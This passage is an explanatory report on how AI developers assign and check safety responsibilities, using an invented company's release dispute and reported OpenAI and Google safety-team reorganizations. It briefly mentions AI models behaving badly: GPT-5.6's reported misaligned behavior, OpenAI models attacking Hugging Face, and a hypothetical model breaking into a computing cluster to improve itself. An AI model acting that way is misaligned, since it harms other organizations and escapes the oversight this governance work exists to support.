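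A company also has to make clear which directors the auditors report to. Under the memorandum with California, OpenAI's company board has an audit and risk committee of only independent directors, while the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit. An auditor who discovered that managers had cut a safety test short would have a reason to go to either committee. A company with two such committees should send both every audit finding about the safety of its models, and decide in advance which one approves the audit plan and can dismiss the chief audit executive.

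## A complete mapping for an invented company, and how to check it

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with 1,500 staff, and the events described below are also invented. It has eight teams: research (420 people), product (610), alignment (60), evaluations (40), trust and safety (130), security (110), policy (30) and legal (50). The other 50 are executives, finance and personnel staff, a chief risk officer with four staff, and three internal auditors.

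The head of research also runs alignment and evaluations, and the head of product also runs trust and safety. The head of research owns each model until its release, and the head of product owns it from then on.

Larkfield lists 20 tasks that affect the safety of its models. Many of these tasks also appear in OpenAI's governance framework. Larkfield uses the six sorting questions to place each task in a line of defense. Work that challenges a task has no row of its own because the overseer column covers it.

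The table shows both the draft and the finished mapping. In entries with an arrow, the draft is on the left and the repair is on the right. The "review group" is a new unit under the chief risk officer. Everyone in the last column reports to the board.

| Task | Owner | Overseer | Source of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to train | Head of research | Chief risk officer | Internal audit |
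| Filter dangerous material out of training data | Head of research | Chief risk officer | None → internal audit |
| Train the model to behave safely | Head of research | Chief risk officer | Outside evaluators |
| Assess the model's alignment | Head of research | Alignment team → review group | Outside evaluators |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Head of research | Evaluations team → review group | Outside evaluators |
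| Keep models contained during tests | Head of evaluations | Chief risk officer | None → internal audit |
| Approve internal use of an unreleased model | None → head of research | Chief risk officer | Internal audit |
| Protect the model's weights | Head of research | Security team → review group | Outside security auditors |
| Approve exceptions to security rules | Head of research | Chief risk officer | None → internal audit |
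| Approve a release | Head of research | Chief risk officer | None → internal audit |
| Choose which customers get access | Head of product | Chief risk officer | Internal audit |
| Set how strict the misuse filter is | Head of product | Chief risk officer | Internal audit |
| Build the misuse filter | Head of product | Trust-and-safety team → review group | Internal audit |
| Approve new uses of a released model | None → head of product | Chief risk officer | Internal audit |
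| Monitor use after release | Head of product | Chief risk officer | None → internal audit |
| Ban abusive accounts | Head of product | Chief risk officer | Internal audit |
| Respond to serious incidents | Head of product | Chief risk officer | None → internal audit |
| Approve rules for users | Head of product | Chief risk officer | Internal audit |
| Decide whether the law requires an incident report | General counsel | Compliance officer | Internal audit |
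| Approve safety commitments | Chief executive | Chief risk officer | Internal audit |

The draft has 12 faults. Two tasks have no owner, four have a team reviewing its own work, and six have no source of assurance. A real company's count could be quite different. Schuett found no public data on how often gaps like these contribute to AI incidents.

### Two tasks without an owner

Nobody was responsible for the internal use of unreleased models because staff had started using them before anyone thought of it as a decision. Larkfield gives that responsibility to the head of research, who already decides who may work with a new model.

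No one was responsible for approving new uses of a released model, such as letting it make purchases for customers. The head of research thought product approved them, and the head of product thought research did. The task goes to the head of product, who owns the model after release.

Neither repair requires hiring anyone, but each will probably take about half a day of an executive's week. Schuett notes that a risk can also go uncovered when the person responsible lacks the expertise, information or time to manage it. Larkfield should therefore relieve both executives of some other work, or the new entries may make little difference.

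### Four tasks with self-review

The alignment team trained the model and also judged whether the training had worked. Three of its researchers move to the review group, where they keep a separate test that the trainers never see.

The evaluations team checked its own tests of dangerous abilities. Three evaluators move to the review group, where they read the test records and can order a rerun. The full pre-launch assessment stays in research for now, so that the review group can check it.

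Security engineers tested the access controls they had built. Larkfield hires two testers for the review group who had no part in building them.

Trust-and-safety staff built the misuse filter and decided whether it was good enough. The review group hires one person to choose and supervise an outside red team.

The review group now has nine people: six transfers and three new hires. The six transfers helped build or test the next model before they moved, so outside evaluators have to review the parts of its release they worked on.

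Research managers complain that the group will repeat work their teams have already done. Schuett accepts that unnecessary duplication wastes labor, but argues that companies facing catastrophic risks should prefer too much coverage to gaps. His argument supports having the group repeat the tests for dangerous abilities, but not check every account ban, which the mapping doesn't require.

### Six tasks without assurance

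Larkfield's auditors had started with the tasks that most resembled their usual work. They left out the other six for different reasons:

| Task | Why the draft left it out | What auditors will check | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a release | Managers saw it as a business decision | Whether a release went ahead despite an unresolved objection | 40 |
| Keep models contained during tests | Evaluators saw it as laboratory routine | Whether test machines can reach the internet | 80 |
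| Respond to serious incidents | The company had never had one | Incident plans, and how staff handle a rehearsal | 80 |
| Filter training data | Auditors lacked the technical skill | Whether known harmful documents got past the filter | 100 |
| Monitor use after release | Managers trusted the monitoring team's own figures | Whether staff acted on alerts | 80 |
| Approve exceptions to security rules | Managers thought a security certificate covered them | Whether each exception has a named approver and an end date | 40 |

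The estimates draw on a sample audit plan by Gomez and colleagues, which allows 100 days each for auditing tests of cyber abilities and a safety filter, and 80 for incident response. The 40-day figures for the two audits of decision-making are guesses that assume these audits should need less work.

The six audits take 420 days in total. If an auditor can spend 200 days a year on audits, Larkfield needs two more auditors and 20 days from outside specialists.

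The board should approve these posts and protect them from later budget cuts. In the survey for the IIA's *Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), 18% of 373 internal auditors said their staff had shrunk in 2025. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*, that was close to the 19% recorded in 2009, during the financial crisis.

### The recount

On paper, all three counts fall to zero. The repairs take 11 people, less than 1% of the staff, and only five are new hires.

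The assurance count is still six on the day Larkfield adopts the mapping, because the new auditors haven't examined anything yet. They can finish the audits of releases, containment and incident response in the first half of the year, which would reduce the count to three. The other audits take the second half. Larkfield should put a date beside each of these entries so the board doesn't mistake a planned audit for a finished one.

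Counting these three kinds of fault also misses overload. The chief risk officer personally oversees 15 of the 20 tasks and still has the same four staff, because the review group is busy with its own four tasks. If the officer can question only five tasks properly, the other ten have an overseer in name only.

### A disputed release, day by day

A few months later, Larkfield plans to release a new model on a Friday, ten working days after the dispute begins. If a model completes at least 20 of 50 hacking tasks, Larkfield's rules require an extra safeguard, identity checks on customers who want to use it for security work. The new model completed 14 tasks in the first test, which allowed an hour per task. A member of the review group ordered a rerun with a four-hour limit.

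Italics mark the points where the table fails.

On day 1, the rerun finishes late, and the model has completed 21 tasks. The evaluators tell the head of research. The reviewer finds out the next day, from a friend in evaluations. *The table lists an overseer for the test but not who must receive the result, or when.* Larkfield should send results to the owner and the reviewer at the same time.

On day 2, the head of research still wants to release the model on time, arguing that few customers would pay for four hours of computing on one task and that a result one task above the limit could be due to chance. The reviewer replies that a serious attacker would pay, and that chance could also have made the score too low. The limit is 40%, but with only 50 tasks the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 56%.

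The head of research also suggests releasing the model now and finishing the paperwork later. The Code of Practice, in the text published by Future of Life Institute, lets a company send its full report on a model to the AI Office up to 15 business days late. To qualify, the company must send an interim report without delay, and the office must consider it to be acting in good faith. Larkfield could therefore postpone the report, but it would still have to complete the full risk assessment before any release in the EU.

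**Day 3.** The reviewer objects in writing and asks for another run with better hacking tools, which needs two days of computing time. The manager of the computing cluster, who works for the head of research, has already promised the machines to a training run. *In the table, the review group has the job of checking the test but no computing time for it.* The chief risk officer gets the machines the next day by appealing to the chief executive. The group should have its own computing allowance, which research can't take back.

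**Day 4.** The chief risk officer and the head of research meet but don't agree. *The table lists an owner and an overseer but has no rule for settling a disagreement between them.* The head of research could still sign the release. Larkfield needs a rule that the chief executive decides whenever the chief risk officer objects in writing.

They still take it to the chief executive, who sides with the head of research but asks for a written justification. OpenAI writes one for its own models and includes foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. Larkfield's head of research does the same, writing that the justification would fail if the model completed more than 22 tasks.

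**Day 6.** The new run ends with 24 tasks completed. This meets the head of research's own condition, but a large customer has already announced the launch, and the chief executive still wants to go ahead. The chief risk officer decides to take the matter to the board's risk committee.

Larkfield's chief risk officer has a direct reporting line to the board, but in practice it consists of a quarterly report. The committee's next meeting is five weeks away, and it takes the officer a day to find the chair's phone number. The officer should have the right to call a meeting within 48 hours.

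If the chief risk officer had given way, the reviewer would have needed another route to the board. Schuett suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Larkfield could adopt this by telling staff which auditor to call and requiring that auditor to inform the board.

**Day 8.** The committee meets by video. Management's paper describes the result as "close to the limit", while the chief risk officer's note gives all three scores: 14, 21 and 24. The directors ask why the company would ignore its own rule. The chief executive has no good answer and postpones the release for three weeks to add the identity checks.

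On **Day 10**, the head of product discovers that 40 early-access customers have been using the model without identity checks since Day 2. A product manager had given them access to collect comments on the design and didn't think of it as a release. *The table has one entry for choosing customers and another for approving a release, but doesn't define when access becomes a release.* This is the most serious failure, because the model was already available while the executives argued about releasing it. Larkfield should count the first use by anyone outside the company, other than testers it has hired, as a release.

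Internal audit then starts an unscheduled review, which can take six to eight weeks according to Gomez and colleagues. The auditors should also check that customers eventually receive the version the evaluators tested, which they can do by comparing the two files' digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the file.

### Signs that a mapping exists only on paper

A company can have good documents and still not follow them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company with written risk registers and incident policies. In 2017, attackers broke in through known flaws it had failed to patch. Anyone checking a mapping therefore needs records of past decisions and interviews with the people involved.

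| Sign | Document that would reveal it | Interview that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded an objection in a year | Release files and risk committee minutes | Ask reviewers when they last disagreed with a release and where they wrote it down |
| Reviewers learn of a model after the company sets the release date | The launch calendar, compared with the first message to reviewers | Ask reviewers how they heard about the last model |
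| Two people each name the other as owner | A risk acceptance with no signature | Ask each of them separately who is accountable if the model causes harm |
| Research can withdraw the reviewers' computing time | The cluster's permissions and its log of canceled jobs | Ask the cluster's manager who can cancel a review job |

A year without a recorded objection may simply mean that reviewers raised problems early and developers fixed them before anyone needed to object formally. In that case, the files should show what changed. One test from Gomez and colleagues is to look for documented cases where the safety framework stopped or materially altered a decision. OpenAI provided a public example in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).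 Most cases will be smaller, such as a stricter filter or a week's delay.

If the files show neither objections nor changes, reviewers may be afraid to speak. An anonymous survey can help show whether they are. The Code's signs of a healthy risk culture include staff saying in such a survey that they are comfortable raising concerns.

A release date set before reviewers hear about the model isn't always a bad sign either, since some companies give every project a provisional date. The checker should find out whether the company has ever moved a date because of a reviewer's finding. If it hasn't done so in several years, reviewers are probably working to a deadline they can't influence.

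Two people who each name the other as owner are harder to excuse. The checker should interview them on the same day, before they can agree on an answer. The checker should also ask about a particular model, because both may say that everyone is responsible if asked about AI risk in general.

An empty log of canceled jobs doesn't prove that the reviewers' computing time is safe. The reviewers may have stopped asking for long runs because research refused the last few, so the checker should also ask them which tests they wanted to run but didn't. If the head of research can still cancel their jobs, the company should remove that permission even if nobody has ever used it.

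## What happens to the mapping when a company reorganizes

A mapping that passes these checks can become inaccurate as soon as the company reorganizes. Suppose Larkfield moves its nine reviewers from the chief risk officer to the head of research. Their tests and written duties stay the same, but the head of research now sets their pay and can cancel a rerun, so their reviews have become the research department's own quality control. Judging that department's tests is still second-line work, but nobody at Larkfield is now independent enough to do it.

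In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, and Google planned to move a team of testers from its AI lab to the division that runs its lobbying.

### OpenAI puts its safety teams under research

In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff he was leaving. Zeff, reporting for Wired, saw a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, about a reorganization that preceded his departure. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

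A newsletter post, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, adds that Glaese reports to Chen. The post is a weaker source than the memo, but its claim is consistent with Chen having announced the change.

It isn't clear how much changed in July, because Zeff doesn't name the executive Heidecke had reported to. Stan counts the July change as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead, so the teams may already have been close to research.

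Other senior posts changed at about the same time:

| Post | Change in July and August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive over the safety teams | Mia Glaese, who also has research duties |
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke → Saachi Jain |
| Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro → unclear |
| Head of product teams | Greg Brockman, standing in for Fidji Simo → Brockman, after Simo stepped down |

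OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, lists the heads of preparedness and safety systems as separate positions. By mid-August, both heads had left those positions. A mapping that listed people by name would have been wrong about both, while one that listed only job titles would have looked correct but omitted that the head of safety systems now reported to a research executive.

Zeff reports that the handover came in the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models. When a head of safety leaves just after a release like that, the successor needs a list of the problems the company decided to accept and those it promised to watch. Otherwise, the company may lose track of its promises.

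### Does the new line fit the separation rule?

Whether OpenAI's arrangement keeps the monitoring of risk separate from research, as the separation rule requires, depends on which executive has the monitoring job. Its published framework doesn't name one. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Glaese.** This would conflict with the rule if Glaese's research duties include making models more capable. If they cover only research on safety, OpenAI would have a better case.
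- **Jain.** This could satisfy the wording, since the rule doesn't restrict whom the monitoring executive reports to. However, Stan reports that Heidecke's work included model alignment and rule-based reward systems, which are used in training, as well as evaluations of dangerous capabilities. If Jain took over all of it, the same person would be responsible for training models and judging them.
- **Someone outside both departments**, such as the chief compliance officer. The July change might then have no effect on compliance with the rule, but that executive would need staff who could find a flaw in the safety teams' work.

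The public record doesn't establish a breach. It also leaves out the facts that matter most for a mapping: who sets Jain's budget, who can cancel a safety test when computing power is short, and whether Jain can go to the board without asking Glaese or Chen.

The change may also have weakened OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, even though the group's written duties have not changed. Its members are internal safety leaders, and most of them may now report to Glaese, a research executive.

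The group's leadership may have changed too. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* describes an earlier restructuring that put all safety governance under the group, which Sandhini Agarwal chaired at the time. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), which doesn't mention whether she was still the chair.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

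In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Schuett had named the team in 2023 as a rare example of a risk management function at a research lab, so its reported disbanding seemed to remove one of the few precedents for a second line at such a company.

OpenAI denied disbanding its preparedness team. A spokesperson said in a statement that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety" (Engadget, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). Engadget understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team.

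Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that in both the Financial Times report and OpenAI's denial, senior staff are responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cyber. The two accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the denial.

Whether anyone combines the results for different risks matters more to a mapping than the team's name. Suppose a new model scores just below the thresholds for cyberattacks and for speeding up AI research. The lead for each risk can correctly report that the model is below the threshold. But a model fairly good at both might be able to break into a computing cluster and use it to improve itself, and neither lead is responsible for assessing that combination.

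Constantin concluded in the original article, written before the denial, that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's reply partly answers this, because Jain receives all three sets of results. But Jain also runs the rest of the safety work and could become as overloaded as Larkfield's chief risk officer. The written assessment for each release should therefore have a section on combined risks, with a named author.

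The three specialists report to Jain, so they are only as independent as Jain is. Dividing the work by subject does have advantages, though. A biologist is probably better than a general manager at directing biology tests, and each subject has a lead who can't assume that a colleague is covering it.

OpenAI closed another team earlier in the year with much less effect on a mapping. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams. The team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission. Unless its members also reviewed releases or did other work on particular risks, it would have left little for anyone to take over. Whether closing a team leaves a gap depends on which of its tasks nobody does anymore.

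### Google moves a responsibility team toward lobbying

Google's reported plan would move a responsibility team farther from research. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that the team of roughly 90 people would leave Google DeepMind in early September and join global affairs, which runs lobbying and public policy. Anyone mapping Google should first confirm that the move went ahead as planned.

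The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

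Moving a team away from the people who build the models should make it more independent by the budget criterion, since its budget would no longer come from an executive who needs the next Gemini model to launch. A complaint that the move reduces the team's independence may therefore seem odd. A weapons test that had been the lab's own quality control could become a second-line check.

But global affairs has its own reasons to dislike a bad result. Suppose the testers find that a new model gives useful help with a chemical weapon in the same week that Google's lobbyists are telling lawmakers that the industry's voluntary safeguards work. The head of global affairs has no training run to protect, but the finding would weaken the lobbyists' argument. A manager could ask for another month of checking or a softer summary without falsifying the finding.

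The testers would also need information from people who no longer report to the same managers. If the testers learn about a change to a model only when they receive the finished version, they may not know what to object to, even if they are free to object.

Shopifreaks adds that Google turned down some staff who asked to move to research groups remaining in DeepMind. This keeps together the expertise the team needs to challenge others, but people who stay against their wishes may leave the company altogether.

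Google made a similar move in 2022, when it placed an earlier responsibility team, known as RESIN, in the compliance unit of global affairs. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Google described the move as more centralized governance, while some team members feared that their work would shift from preventing harm to consumers toward protecting Google.

In 2024, the company moved other teams in the opposite direction. Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams in its research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". They may not be the same people as the 90 in 2026, but the company's reason for the 2024 move was to be closer to the models, and its reason for the 2026 move was to be closer to other responsibility teams. Both are real advantages, so a mapping has to record what each move gives up.

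DeepMind's place within Google is changing too. Demis Hassabis is giving up the chief executive post, and no one will replace him. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that this meant Google was partly absorbing the lab. A Google spokesperson said Hassabis was moving into an expanded role focused on science and long-term strategy. If decisions about models move to Google's headquarters, a mapping of DeepMind alone may list owners who no longer make those decisions.

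The table compares the two companies' changes. Its entries on pressure are inferences from what each executive is responsible for.

| | OpenAI: safety teams under research | Google: responsibility team under global affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models in development | Probably better | Probably worse, according to staff |
| Likely pressure from above | To release on time | To avoid findings that weaken the company's case to lawmakers |
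| Wording of the separation rule | Doubtful if the research executive also monitors risk | Probably satisfied |
| What the company should add | A reviewer outside research who can order a rerun | Direct access to test records, and a route to the board that bypasses global affairs |

The arrangement that fits the separation rule better isn't clearly safer. The rule concerns research and product development, so an executive who handles lobbying can meet it and still have a strong interest in how the results look.

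### The case for embedding safety in development

Chen gave two reasons for OpenAI's change. In the memo quoted by Zeff, he wrote that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and release cycles were much shorter. In a statement also carried by Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, he said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

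There is a serious argument for placing safety researchers within development teams, where they can learn about plans early. Suppose a team decides in March to train a model that works for days without supervision. A safety researcher on the team can start designing tests and monitoring that week. A reviewer in another department may not hear about the plan until June, when changing it would mean discarding three months of training. If release cycles are short, reviewers who must formally request access to each version might finish testing one model after its successor is ready.

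Objections from Google's own staff also support the argument. They worried that being outside the lab would make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were doing.

The main drawback of a merged department is that it can settle its disagreements in private. If the head of safety wants two more weeks and a research lead wants to launch on Friday, their shared boss can decide informally, and the chief executive receives one agreed recommendation. If the two report to different executives, the dispute has to go higher and will probably leave a record. Most disputes are small enough that settling them informally is an advantage, but the shared boss also decides which disputes count as small.

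An invented calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose an embedded team finds 90 of every 100 serious flaws because it sees everything early, while a separate team finds 75. If a company can have only one team and always acts on what it finds, the embedded team is the better choice. But suppose the embedded team's boss, under pressure to launch, sets aside one in five of its findings. The company then acts on:

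90 × 4/5 = 72 flaws

That is fewer than the 75 the company would act on if it had a separate team and never ignored that team's findings. But it could ignore some of those findings too, so the comparison could go either way.

The better option is to have both. If the separate team also finds 75% of the 28 flaws that the embedded team missed or its boss set aside, the company acts on 21 more:

72 + (28 × 0.75) = 93 flaws

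This assumes those 28 flaws are no harder to find than the rest. If both teams use the same tests, they will tend to miss the same flaws and the gain will be smaller.

Chen's reasons therefore support embedding the people who build safeguards and test early versions. They are much weaker reasons for a research executive to control the final judgment on a launch, because that judgment comes late and the reviewers need access to records more than they need to attend planning meetings. A company could, for example, embed 50 safety staff in research and keep five reviewers outside it.

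### The model OpenAI didn't release

The best evidence for OpenAI's arrangement came two months after the merger, when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and that Jain said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

The safety head, who reported to a research executive, neither found a reason to approve the flagship model nor lost the argument, though critics of embedding might have predicted one or the other. The case is also stronger than a postponed meeting or a stricter filter would be, because a company loses money and attention when it gives up a planned release.

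However, one case can't show how often the arrangement works. Outsiders learn when the company stops a release, but not when someone persuades the safety team to drop an objection. In this case, the test result may also have been too bad to dispute. A model that clearly fails its alignment tests would probably worry its own developers. A reviewer's independence matters most when a result is close to the limit and everyone is tired of arguing.

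OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face that summer, so releasing another model with known problems would have been especially hard to defend. The same team might find it harder to stop a release after a year without such an incident.

Who made the decision also matters. If Jain raised the objection and Glaese or Chen agreed, the research department controlled its own risk well, as a good first line should. If research wanted to go ahead and the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive overruled it, a check outside the merged department controlled the risk. The release file should record who decided, and OpenAI's internal auditors or embedded assessors could check it.

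The shelving is good evidence that an embedded team can help stop a release, but it doesn't show that OpenAI can do without a separate reviewer.

### The dismissals and a resignation

Within days of the shelving, people who had worked on safety at OpenAI criticized the company. It had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, reportedly over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

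In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues denied being the source of a leak to the news site The Information. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for such work at the time. Balesni had discussed cross-company safety commitments with outsiders and had kept his managers informed. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that the IT department had failed to remove, and had reported it within minutes.

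The letter gives one side of a dispute, and its writers have an interest in defending their conduct. It doesn't show on its own that OpenAI dismissed them for criticizing its models. But a company can discourage dissent without punishing it. If employees can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are allowed, the cautious ones will stop having them, and the evaluator will learn less.

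During a reorganization, an employee who had a manager's spoken permission to share test results with METR may get a new manager who knows nothing about it. The company should put such permissions in writing and have the new manager confirm or withdraw them. It could also require someone outside the reporting line, such as the chief compliance officer, to review any dismissal of a person who judges releases. The reviewer wouldn't need a veto, but should tell the board's risk committee if the person had an unresolved objection.

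Korbak and colleagues also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI's November announcement of those assessments, which involve METR, addresses one of their main fears. They had also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations, but protocols written for the assessors won't necessarily specify what employees may tell them.

David Robinson resigned at about the same time. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, which covered the resignation, reported no connection with the dismissals.

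In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, Robinson argued that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint as about culture, not a missing rule. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

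Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable. OpenAI had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in July, when it said its trouble with a long-running model during internal use had reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

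They may both be right about different failures. Trying a model on a few employees is a good way to find problems the company can undo, and embedded safety staff can fix those problems quickly. A quick fix helps much less when the first failure is an attack on another company.

Robinson calls for safeguards like those at nuclear plants, which have backup systems designed so that one fault doesn't disable them all. Two safety teams that share a boss, a test environment and a deadline are a poor backup for each other, however good each is. For the most dangerous models, that is a reason to accept some of the duplication and delay that Chen's merger was meant to reduce.

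### Questions to ask again after a reorganization

The executive planning the change should answer these questions in writing before it takes effect. Internal audit should check the answers after the next release, because by then people will have found out which of their old habits no longer work.

1. Who now owns each open risk, and have they accepted it in writing? A new head of product may not know about a weakness that the previous one agreed to tolerate.
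2. Who sets the reviewers' pay, budget and computing time? If that executive also runs something they judge, the company needs another reviewer for it.
3. What can reviewers no longer see? The easiest way to find out is to have one of them open the test records for the latest model in the week after the move.
4. Who combines the results from different kinds of tests? This needs a person's name, especially if a single team used to do it.
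5. Which objections and promised follow-ups were still open on the day of the change? The departing manager should hand over the list before leaving.
6. Do the members of each review committee still come from more than one reporting line? If they don't, the company should change the membership even if the committee's rules allow it.
7. Can reviewers still reach the board, and may they still talk to outside evaluators? The new managers should confirm both in writing.
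8. Do the company's documents still match its structure? A signatory of the Code of Practice describes its allocation of responsibilities to the AI Office, so it should check whether that description now names a position that is vacant, or an executive who has since taken charge of research.
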